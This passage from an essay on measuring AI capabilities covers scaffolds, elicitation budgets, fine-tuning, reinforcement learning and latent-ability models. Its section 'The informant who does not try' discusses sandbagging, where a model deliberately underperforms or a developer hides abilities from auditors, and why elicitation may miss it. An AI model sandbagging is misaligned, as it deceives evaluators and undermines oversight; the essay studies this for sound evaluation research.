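Models varied widely around these averages. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so one extra solution adds 8 points to a model's score. McFadyen and colleagues used a single simple scaffold and describe their results as a conservative lower bound.

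A flat result may also come from the scaffold. To prevent endless repetition, the scaffold ended an attempt when another model judged three answers in a row equivalent. In the condition without feedback, this rule ended between 92% and 100% of attempts on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench. Millions of tokens were left, but the scaffold gave the models no productive way to use them.

### Different scaffolds

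Starace held the models and questions fixed and varied the scaffold. The test used 53 questions from the easiest level of GAIA and 86 from the next. GAIA is a benchmark for general assistants that requires web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. Starace planned three attempts at each question for every combination of model and scaffold, and 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs finished.

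In the first scaffold, ReAct, a model alternates between reasoning and using tools. In the second, Planner-Actor-Rater, the same model takes three roles, breaking the task into parts, carrying them out and reviewing progress. In the third, planner-then-executor, the model writes a complete plan without tools, then carries it out in response to a fresh prompt.

The table shows the difference in accuracy between each model's best and worst scaffold. It leaves out runs affected by a software fault in the connection to Anthropic's models.

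| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 points | 6 points |

Before running the experiment, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. On Level 1, the three Anthropic models fit the prediction, with the gap shrinking from Haiku, the weakest, to Opus, the strongest. But on Level 2, Opus had the largest gap of all, getting 56% of the questions right with ReAct and 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater. GPT-5.5, another leading model, had small gaps on both levels, so stronger models did not consistently have smaller or larger gaps.

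The 28-point gap for Opus on Level 2 leaves out the faulty runs, and it falls to 14 points if they count as wrong answers. Leaving them out may overstate how well the two planning scaffolds did, because the fault affected fetching web pages and may have removed some of the harder questions. ReAct also had a full web browser instead of a search tool, and no text editor, so the tools may explain part of the gap. Starace switched off extended reasoning for every model to save money, and the gaps could be different with it on.

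The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, which makes them easier to compare. With planner-then-executor, Gemini got its best Level 2 result, 86%, at a lower cost per correct answer than any other combination. With the same scaffold, Haiku answered only 22.6% of Level 1 questions correctly, clearly below its results with the other two scaffolds. More elaborate elicitation can therefore lower a score, and the best scaffold for one model may not suit another.

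### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. According to Starace, METR's paper on the method says that proper elicitation can make a very large difference and treats the published horizons as reasonable lower bounds. METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models and less on the others. The difference between two models' horizons may therefore partly reflect how much tuning each received.

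By early 2026 the tasks had become a problem because the best models were completing nearly all of them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most of the tasks took people eight hours or less. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6's result as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite had few very long tasks and that METR had often guessed how long people would need for them. The interval does not account for any improvement from a better scaffold.

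METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's evidence on public models, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

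Cost is one reason for the difficulty. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars.

Elicitation is harder when tasks are slow and need human grading. An evaluator can try a hundred prompts on a task that takes minutes and has an automatic checker. But if the model's task is to design an evaluation, and a person has to read and grade each design, the evaluator can try only a few prompts and gets little feedback on what to change next. Failures on tasks of judgment are therefore weaker evidence of a missing ability than failures on coding tasks, unless the evaluators put in much more work. A laboratory can still use these failures to predict how a model would do if given such work today.

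### Which conditions count as ideal?

Chomsky's ideal speaker has no limits on memory, but a similar definition of a model's competence, as what it would do with unlimited tokens, attempts and tools, would be far too generous. Harding and Sharadin's imaginary program UNIFORM, which picks every token at random, will eventually answer any question correctly if it can keep submitting until a checker accepts an answer.

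Miller and Chomsky avoided this problem because they gave their calculator only more working space. Giving a model a larger token budget or letting it summarize its earlier work is similar. But telling a model whether each answer is right gives it information about the answer, and a score with tools describes the model and tools together. Calling all of these "better conditions" hides what each one contributes.

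The results for Humanity's Last Exam show how much the choice matters. The figures in McFadyen and colleagues work out to roughly these averages for the same six models and the same questions:

| Conditions | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| The model's first answer | 24% |
| Repeated answers without feedback, if any one of them is right | 33% |
| Repeated answers with feedback on each | 50% |
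| Ten shorter attempts within the same total budget, with and without feedback combined | 61% |

All four numbers measure what the models can do, but for different people. Someone who asks a question and takes the first answer gets the 24%. Someone who can recognize the right answer among several, which usually takes some expertise, gets the 33%. The 50% requires a reliable checker. Programmers often have one because they can run their code against tests, but someone with an unsolved question in medieval history does not. McFadyen and colleagues accept that their feedback condition is less realistic for such questions.

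A capability claim should state what resources the model had. For example, an evaluator could write "the model answers half of these questions within five million tokens, if something tells it when an answer is right" instead of "the model can answer these questions". Readers can then judge whether the people they are concerned with have those resources.

For safety evaluators, the relevant resources are usually those of a possible attacker. AISI uses elicitation experiments to represent malicious actors with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. A state laboratory may run many agents for weeks, while a lone amateur may only have a chatbot subscription. Low-budget results also matter, because many more people can misuse a model if it succeeds at a dangerous task for a few dollars than if success costs a million dollars.

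A company choosing a model for customer service needs to know how well the model works in the setup the company will pay for, not how much more the model could do if evaluators tried harder. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that elicitation does not always mean looking for a model's upper limit, and advises evaluators to match the conditions in which people will use the model.

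### When to stop

Specifying a budget makes the question answerable in principle, but an evaluator still can't try every prompt, tool and scaffold that fits within it. Finding a set-up that raises the score proves that the earlier score understated what the model can do, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists, unless the model already gets everything right. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate alone does not show whether more engineering would help, or how much each extra unit of effort would improve the result.

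The simplest rule for evaluators is to stop when the time or money runs out, as METR did after its two to three weeks of tuning. The effort is then easy to report, but evaluators don't learn how much further the score might have risen.

A better rule is to stop when the returns become small. McFadyen and colleagues measured how fast a score y was still rising at the largest budget, B:

g = [y(B) − y(B/2)] / log₁₀ 2

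This gives the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and they counted anything below one point as weak growth. If doubling the budget raises a score from 60.0% to 60.2%, then g is 0.2 / 0.301, or about 0.7, and the curve counts as flat. If it raises the score to 62%, then g is about 6.6 and the evaluator should keep increasing the budget.

A flat curve shows only that adding more of the same resource has stopped helping. Scores on HealthBench barely rose with more tokens, but when McFadyen and colleagues divided the budget among ten separate attempts, the share of conversations with at least one good response (one that scored above the median) rose from 50% to 78%. Some of that rise is expected, because responses vary and ten attempts give more chances of a good one, but an evaluator who looked only at the token curve would have missed it.

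Reading the failures gives a more informative rule. METR has asked evaluators to write down what happened in every failed run and why the model failed. They may then accept a failure if, for example, it is a real one that they tried and failed to fix on the practice tasks, or if it remained after they had dealt with the five biggest sources of failure on those tasks. If half of the failures are formatting errors, the evaluator has more work to do. If the model keeps choosing a hopeless strategy whatever the prompt, it is more likely to lack the ability, though a more skilled evaluator might still find a fix.

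Safety evaluators can also stop elicitation early if they leave a margin for what more effort might add. According to *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, weak elicitation is acceptable if the developer will be doing the full evaluation by the time a model crosses a dangerous threshold. If the threshold is 60% on some test, and strong elicitation has never added more than 20 points to a quick result, a model that scores 25% in a quick test is probably safe to pass. One that scores 45% needs the full evaluation.

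The margin is only as reliable as the record it is based on. In Starace's results, Opus had a larger gap than Sonnet on the harder questions, so a margin taken from older or weaker models may be too small. The margin also has to allow for methods that nobody has invented yet, and for further training by users if the weights are public. AISI considers repeated evaluations essential because new scaffolds and elicitation methods can change what a model does after its release.

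In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulators require developers to state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations, including the assumption that their elicitation was adequate. They think many of these assumptions can't yet be well justified. For elicitation, a developer could at least report its budget, the set-ups it tried, how much the last few improved the score, and why it stopped. An outside evaluator could then spend another week on the same model and see whether the score changes.

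## Does further training reveal an ability or create one?

Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a particular task, changes a model's weights. This makes a higher score harder to interpret than one gained through better prompts, tools or larger budgets, which leave the weights unchanged. Suppose a model's score on chemistry questions rises from 30% to 80% after fine-tuning. The training may have removed an obstacle, such as a habit of answering in the wrong format, or it may have taught the model chemistry. The old score understated the model's ability only in the first case. Kenny's criterion, that the injured patient would speak English again without relearning it, is hard to apply here because a model can recover an ability through training as well as learn a new one.

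*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) instead defines a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A tester may ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but may not put a French–English dictionary in the prompt, because the dictionary would supply the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that this definition leaves out abilities that a little fine-tuning would bring out. A company that releases a model's weights can't ignore those abilities, because anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune the model.

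### How to tell revealing from teaching

An ability that appears after very little training was probably there already. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains why one example can be enough to reveal it. "What is 2 + 2?" has several correct answers, including "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2". A model that could give any of them needs only one example to learn which kind of answer the tester wants.

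To measure how much a model learns, they train it on one example at a time. Before each example, they take the probability p that the model assigns to the correct answer and compute −log₂ p, which is the model's loss in bits. If ℓᵢ is the loss on example i and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples, the excess description length is

EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L)

Suppose two models start with a loss of 3 bits (a probability of one in eight) and finish with a loss of 0.5 bits (a probability of about 0.7). The first makes all of this improvement after one example, so its EDL is 2.5 bits. The second improves steadily over 1,000 examples, so its EDL is about 1,250 bits. The two models have the same starting score and the same final score, but the second needed 500 times as much information from training. Training probably revealed an ability the first model already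 had and created a new one in the second.

*Bits That Count* applies this measure to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and other tasks. It finds that revealing an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform comparably. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limits how many parameters training can change, rather than how many examples it uses. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold about as much information as 200 characters of text, which leaves little room for a complicated new skill.

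A small amount of training can still teach a model something simple, such as one new fact. It can also teach the model to write "The answer is X", which may raise its score sharply before it learns anything about the subject. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the loss only on the answer itself.

Testers can also check whether the improvement carries over to questions that were not in the training data. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) used artificial biographies to train models to combine facts stored in their weights with facts in the prompt. Models trained directly on the combined task scored 90% on facts and reasoning paths they had seen, but 18% on new ones, so they had mostly memorized their training data. A high score on new questions would have ruled that out, but it would not have shown that the models had the ability before training. A newly taught skill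 can also carry over, as when a child who has just learned long division applies it to new problems.

To tell whether training revealed an ability or created one, a tester can give the same training to a similar model that lacks the ability. If 50 chemistry examples raise both models from 30% to 80%, the examples are probably enough to teach the task. If the comparison model reaches only 35%, the first model must already have had something the comparison model lacked. *Bits That Count* supports this reasoning with controlled experiments in which the pattern of learning depended on whether a model had relevant prior knowledge. Outside such experiments, however, a tester seldom knows which models lack the ability, and two models may differ in how quickly they learn any task.

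### Experiments with known hidden abilities

Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by training models to hide known abilities. The models did a task well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise imitated a weaker model. The score with the password showed what each model could do, and the researchers then tried to reach that score without the password.

Fine-tuning on good examples worked very well. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, a single worked solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter carries much less information than a full solution. The number of examples can therefore be misleading, which is one reason to count bits of information instead.

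Training on one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others. A model that hid its abilities in both code and mathematics could recover both from examples of one, often even when the two abilities had different passwords.

Training on worked solutions from a weaker model was less effective. The locked model did better than the weaker model but often stayed far below its own score with the password, however many solutions it received. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and training favours the successful ones. This recovered most of the hidden performance in coding, but it did much worse in mathematics when so few of the model's attempts succeeded that there was little to reward.

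*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared more methods and added a kind of model designed to resist elicitation. On multiple-choice questions, better prompts recovered the hidden ability in both kinds of model, but steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs, did not. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the hidden ability of the more resistant models. An evaluator using only prompts would have assessed the more resistant kind of model correctly on the multiple-choice questions but badly underestimated it at coding.

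These experiments show that training on a few examples can restore a hidden ability. To infer that an ability was hidden because it appeared after a few examples, researchers also need to know how often the same training produces the same gain in models that never had the ability. The hidden abilities may also have been unusually easy to recover, because Greenblatt and colleagues had trained their models to perform these tasks well. When they built small models that had hidden an ability from the start of training, recovery took two to four times as much data.

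### When is one success in many attempts evidence?

Some abilities show themselves occasionally without further training. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a probability of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.87, of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. If the problem is to write a program that passes a demanding set of tests, even one success is good evidence of some ability, because a random program would almost never pass.

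A model that guesses among four options has p = 0.25, so its chance of being right at least once in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.75²⁰, or about 0.997. Repeated sampling, like trying many templates, is evidence of ability only when the model succeeds more often than it would by guessing.

With enough attempts, a model can guess the right answer even when there are many possible answers. Answers on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition that researchers often use as a benchmark, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The chance that at least one random guess is right is about 10% with 100 attempts and 64% with 1,024. A model that can narrow down the range without solving the problem would do better.

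Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, checked for lucky answers by reading the models' reasoning. They found at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 school arithmetic problems that a model had solved at least once but in less than 5% of its attempts. They found the same for five of the six AIME problems they could judge. Most of these rare successes were therefore not just luck, though the samples were small.

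### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Yue and colleagues used pass@k to study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way of training models to reason. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Many researchers had credited this method with giving models new ways to reason.

Yue and colleagues compared trained models with their base models, the same models before further training. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. They concluded that training mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, an effect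 researchers call sharpening.

Training can raise a model's score on one attempt while lowering its score with many attempts. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any given attempt, and that after training it always solves 60 of them and never solves the other 40. Its score on one attempt rises from 5% to 60%, but its score with 100 attempts at each problem falls from about 99% to 60%.

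There is a simple reason to expect sharpening. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain that a common training method scores each attempt by comparing it with the others on the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If one of eight attempts succeeds, it gets an advantage of about 2.6 and the seven failures get about −0.4 each, so training favours the successful attempt. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model with a 2% chance of success has only a 15% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. With this training, the model therefore learns least from the hardest problems, which might require new methods.

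Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, found the same pattern in tasks that require a model to use tools over many steps. They tested 14 pairs of base and trained models on three benchmarks, with up to 128 attempts per task. In most cases the base model eventually solved more tasks. The effect was especially large for Google's Gemma 4 31B on WebShop, a simulated online shop:

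| Result over 128 attempts | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Always succeeded | 0.0% of tasks | 26.0% of tasks |
| Sometimes succeeded | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never succeeded | 12.4% | 44.0% |

The companies that made these models have not fully disclosed their training methods, which probably included more than reinforcement learning. Oh and colleagues switched off the trained models' extended reasoning and gave the base models extra software to help them use tools. Their results are strong evidence that training can make some tasks harder to solve with many attempts, but weaker evidence about what reinforcement learning does by itself.

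### The case for new abilities

Other researchers reply that the training runs were too short or too narrow. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes their view that reinforcement learning can lead a model to new solutions, given unfamiliar tasks and enough training time. The best-known example is ProRL, which trains models for more steps on a wider range of tasks and periodically resets the reference model used to limit how far training can drift.

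*What Broke & Why* (2026), a report on practical experience with reinforcement learning, supports Yue and colleagues on standard training but leaves ProRL's claim open. With 64 attempts per problem, the base model solved 20 of 30 problems and the trained model solved 19. The trained model solved none of the ten problems that the base model had failed. The team therefore cancelled a longer run, though it had not tried ProRL's method. Since that method includes longer training, the short run was weak evidence about whether ProRL works.

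A model that solves fewer problems in total after training may also solve some new ones. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems while training a model with seven billion parameters. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but failed a larger number that the base model had solved. Most of this loss came with little benefit. On two benchmarks, the later part of training raised the average score on one attempt from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the score with 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

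The base model may already have been able to solve some of the newly solved problems, since a model that solves a problem 0.5% of the time has a 28% chance of failing all 256 attempts. Chen and colleagues have better evidence. They trained a model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, using a method that lowered the probability of the wrong answers so that the model could learn from failure alone. On two difficult benchmarks, the trained model then solved more problems in 256 attempts than the base model did. This suggests some of the narrowing comes from the choice of training problems and could be avoided.

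Cai and colleagues combined reinforcement learning with teaching. In each of three rounds, they trained the model on about 20 worked solutions to problems at or just beyond its limit, then continued with reinforcement learning. Across five models, the score with 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The solutions clearly helped, but it is hard to say whether they taught new methods. Needing so few examples would normally suggest that the model already nearly had the ability. But the solutions came from a stronger source, and Yue and colleagues agree that a model can gain new abilities by learning from a stronger model's reasoning.

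### What counts as new?

Much of the dispute depends on how rarely a model can succeed at a task and still count as able to do it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, consider a five-step problem where errors accumulate as they do in the Tower of Hanoi. If training raises a model's success rate on each step from 30% to 70%, its chance of solving the whole problem rises from about 0.2% (0.3⁵) to about 17% (0.7⁵). They count this as a new ability, although training only made the model better at steps it could already sometimes do.

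They tested the idea by training models on single steps in four artificial algebraic systems, including one based on a Rubik's Cube, and testing them on problems with two to five steps. The success rate on the longer problems closely followed the product of the success rates for the individual steps. This supports their account of how the improvement happens, but calling the ability new depends on their definition, under which a model is incapable if it succeeds less than about 2.3% of the time. In the five-step example, the untrained model would still have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts, so it already had the ability by the standard that Yue and colleagues use.

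The case for new abilities is stronger when a model has the parts of a task but has not learned to combine them. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models first learned functions such as f and g separately. Reinforcement learning then taught them to compute f(g(x)), and the skill of combining functions transferred to new settings. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* likewise found that reinforcement learning could build a combined skill, but only in models that had already mastered the separate ones.

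Knowing the parts is not always enough. In Qu's own experiments with three small models, some could reliably perform every part of a task and still failed to improve, because they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest number of examples of complete solutions gave reinforcement learning something to work with, and the models then improved substantially. Qu therefore argues that the answer depends on the model's starting point:

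- If it sometimes solves the whole task, reinforcement learning makes those successes more frequent.
- If it can do the parts but rarely combines them, reinforcement learning may teach the combination, provided that some attempts succeed.
- If it lacks some of the parts, it probably needs other training first.

This account fits the evidence better than either general claim. It explains why Yue and colleagues found sharpening on mathematics that base models could already do, while experiments with withheld combinations found more than sharpening. It also allows training to produce a reliable skill without adding much knowledge. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, looked for added knowledge inside a one-billion-parameter model as it trained on school arithmetic. The model's first-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, but probes of its activations detected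 planted reasoning errors about equally well throughout. The study tested one small model and one kind of internal information, so it cannot rule out other changes.

Most of these experiments used open models with at most about 35 billion parameters. They provide little evidence about what much longer training does to the largest models. But a rare success matters to an evaluator whether further training reveals an ability or creates one. If a model's weights are public and it completes a dangerous task in 2% of attempts, someone with a reliable way to check the results may be able to train it to succeed much more often.

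### The informant who does not try

The people who judge sentences for linguists may be tired or misunderstand the question, but they don't normally try to hide their knowledge of English. A model, however, may underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a developer could hide a model's abilities from auditors, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' high emissions. A model could also underperform without its developer wanting it to, because a low score serves some goal the model has acquired.

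When a model may be underperforming deliberately, its failures are not good evidence that it lacks an ability. A model that imitates a weaker one may answer easy questions correctly and fail hard ones, just as the weaker model would. Giving it more time, clearer wording or different tasks may not change this pattern. Harding and Sharadin's test of whether a model is trying may also miss the underperformance, because a model that gives consistent wrong answers can pass.

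Repeated attempts are also much less informative if a model is deliberately withholding answers. The formula for pass@k assumes that each attempt is an independent chance to succeed. If the model withholds the answer every time for the same reason, a thousand failures are hardly better evidence of inability than one. A score is still a lower bound on ability, because a model cannot solve a hard problem by pretending. But an evaluator needs some independent reason to think the model is trying before treating its failures as the limit of its ability.

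Fine-tuning is a partial remedy because it can change a model's behaviour without the model's cooperation. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend it wherever evaluators have the access they need. But fine-tuning on examples requires good examples, which nobody may be able to produce if the hidden ability exceeds that of human experts. Reinforcement learning does not need such examples, but it fails if the model never uses the ability, because there are then no successful attempts to reward.

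Experiments with passwords may also make these methods look more reliable than they are. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that a model trained to respond to a password may be easier to elicit than one that underperforms because of its own goals or its reasoning about the test. A method could therefore recover every ability that researchers have hidden and still miss one that a model conceals for its own reasons.

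## Can latent ability be estimated from a pattern of successes and failures?

An evaluator who can't retrain a model may still learn what it can do from which questions it gets right and wrong. Educational testers have worked on this problem for decades, because a pupil who knows how to subtract sometimes gets a subtraction wrong, and one who doesn't sometimes guesses right. They treat ability as latent, meaning that they can't observe it directly and have to estimate it from the answers.

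### Slips and guesses

The simplest approach uses two error rates. The slip rate, s, is the probability that someone who has the ability gets a question wrong. The guess rate, g, is the probability that someone who lacks it gets the question right. *A statistical framework for dynamic cognitive diagnosis in digital learning environments* (2025) uses one such model, DINA, which it credits to Haertel (1984) and Junker and Sijtsma (2001).

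Suppose an evaluator thinks an AI model is as likely to have an ability as to lack it, and the model gets a question with four options wrong. If s = 0.1 and g = 0.25, Bayes' rule gives

P(able | wrong) = 0.5s / [0.5s + 0.5(1 − g)] = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.375) ≈ 0.12

One failure lowered the probability of competence from 0.5 to 0.12. But an awkward prompt may make a competent model fail more often. If the prompt raises the slip rate s to 0.4, the same failure lowers the probability only to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.375), or about 0.35. A correct answer would have raised the probability to 0.78 with the lower slip rate and to 0.71 with the higher one, so the awkward prompt weakens the evidence from failures much more than from successes.

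Asking more questions helps if the slips are independent. Even with s = 0.4, five failures in a row lower the probability to 0.04. But if the same phrase in the prompt causes the model to slip every time, five failures are hardly better evidence than one.

The method also requires that a competent test-taker succeed more often than a guesser, which *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix* (2018) writes as 1 − s > g. If a prompt made a competent model fail 80% of the time, the model would be right less often than one guessing among four options, and a correct answer would be evidence against its competence. GPT-3.5's 4% score at choosing the longer of two words may be an example.

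Many questions require more than one skill. In the DINA model, a test-taker must have all the skills a question requires, and someone who has three out of four is no more likely to succeed than someone who has none. A table called a Q-matrix records which skills each question requires. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) and *SkillEval* (2026) apply such models to AI.

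### Ability as a quantity

Item response theory treats ability as a matter of degree instead of something a test-taker either has or lacks. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give its common two-parameter formula:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. When ability equals difficulty, the probability of success is 50%. With a = 1, the probability is 88% when ability is two units above difficulty and 12% when it is two units below.

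Testers usually give the same questions to many people and estimate the ability of each person and the difficulty of each question by finding the values that make the results most probable. Because these estimates account for difficulty, testers can compare people who answered different questions. For example, 60% on a hard test can indicate more ability than 80% on an easy one.

The formula assumes that more ability never lowers the chance of success, and that a single number captures everything relevant about the test-taker. Testers normally also assume that results on different questions are independent once ability and difficulty are fixed. If *a* is the same for every question, the estimate of ability depends only on how many answers are right. A model that solved the 50 easiest questions out of 100 would get the same estimate as one that solved the 50 hardest, although the second result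 should make an evaluator suspect a problem with the test or the model.

The two-parameter formula also leaves no room for slips on easy questions. A test-taker four units above a question's difficulty should get it right 98% of the time. If a model slips on a tenth of all questions, however easy they are, it can't do better than 90%, which the formula would read as an ability only about 2.2 units above the difficulty. Testers can allow for slips and guesses with a longer version:

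P(correct) = g + (1 − s − g) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

This gives a very weak test-taker a success rate of g and a very strong one a success rate of 1 − s. But the tester now has to estimate s and g as well.

The theory is also difficult to apply to AI because its estimates depend on who else took the test. The population of human test-takers changes slowly, but developers release new AI models every few weeks, and adding them to the analysis can change the estimates for the old ones.

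### Working out one system's abilities

To avoid this dependence, *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) estimates the abilities of one system at a time. It introduces measurement layouts, diagrams with equations that connect a system's abilities and a task's features to the system's probability of success on it.

One example is an agent in a simulated 3D world that has to find a reward hidden behind one of three walls. The agent must understand that the reward still exists when it is out of sight (object permanence), remember which wall it is behind, and navigate to it. It could fail because it lacks any one of these abilities. But if it does well on other tasks that need only memory or navigation, the most likely explanation is that it lacks object permanence.

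Burden and colleagues first tried this on 68 agents entered in the Animal-AI Olympics competition, using 69 tasks. For each agent they estimated navigation ability, visual ability, left-right bias, and a noise level, similar to the slip rate, for failures the other factors did not explain. Their equations multiply the chances of success at seeing and navigating, because an agent that can't see the reward can't use its navigation ability to reach it. If those chances are 0.5 and 0.8, the agent succeeds 40% of the time before any adjustment for noise.

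Burden and colleagues held back a fifth of the tasks and found that, for agents that succeeded between 20% and 70% of the time, the layout predicted results on those tasks better than the agent's average score did. Nobody knew these agents' true abilities, however, so the team ran a second test. Half of them simulated 30 agents with abilities they had chosen, and the other half, who had not seen those choices, tried to infer the abilities from the agents' results on object permanence tasks.

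They described about 75% of the agents correctly. They were especially good at identifying agents that had object permanence but failed because of another weakness, such as poor navigation. But they did not identify the "fraudsters", agents that lacked object permanence and used a substitute, such as going to where they had last seen the reward.

The layout also wrongly estimated the abilities of an agent that showed object permanence only when the reward was under a cup. It had no variable for the type of task. The cup tasks happened to be the only object permanence tasks without platforms, so the layout attributed the agent's failures on the other object permanence tasks to a lack of object permanence and trouble with platforms. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error in estimating object permanence was 0.28 across all 30 agents, but 0.13 for the 13 agents whose behaviour depended only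 on factors in the layout. The method's accuracy therefore depends on how completely the evaluator lists the possible causes of failure.

### General scales of task demands

Writing such a list for every test takes a lot of expert work. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) provides one set of scales for all text-based tests. Eighteen scales rate how much a question demands, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Eleven of them cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two rate how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. A nineteenth label, unguessability, gives the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

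GPT-4o used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On a sample that five people also rated, its ratings correlated well with their consensus (0.86 on average). Zhou and colleagues then tested 15 models, from OpenAI's early Babbage-002 to its o1, all of which are now well behind the best models.

They define a model's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half of the time. To estimate it, they use only questions on which no other demand is higher than the one they are measuring. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, got 62% of 3,785 such questions right for knowledge of natural science, and its estimated ability was 4.3. This estimate is meant to describe the model regardless of the mix of questions. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower the model's average below 40%, but its estimated ability would still be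 4.3.

The demands can also be used to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands on those scales are 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is lower than the question demands.

Zhou and colleagues made their main predictions by training a separate statistical program for each model to predict from the 19 labels which questions the model would get right. They compared this approach with two programs that used the text of the question. One used a standard numerical summary of the words, and the other was a fine-tuned Llama model. The table shows the probability that each program rated a question the model got right above one it got wrong. Guessing would give 0.5. The figures are averages across the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

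| Source of the questions | 19 labels | Summary of words | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks used in training | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The labels' advantage was largest on new benchmarks, where prediction is most useful. They were less reliable for reasoning models, which most resemble today's models. For o1, the figure fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues think this is partly because their collection had too few very hard questions, and they propose extending the scales beyond level 5 as models improve.

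Other researchers have since built on the scales. *Scales++* (2025) uses them to choose smaller sets of test questions. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) combined rated demands with measurement layouts, using 19,535 questions to estimate the abilities of six Google and OpenAI models on eight scales, including language, social cognition and planning. All six models did best on knowledge, language and social cognition, and Gemini 3.1 Pro stood out for its planning.

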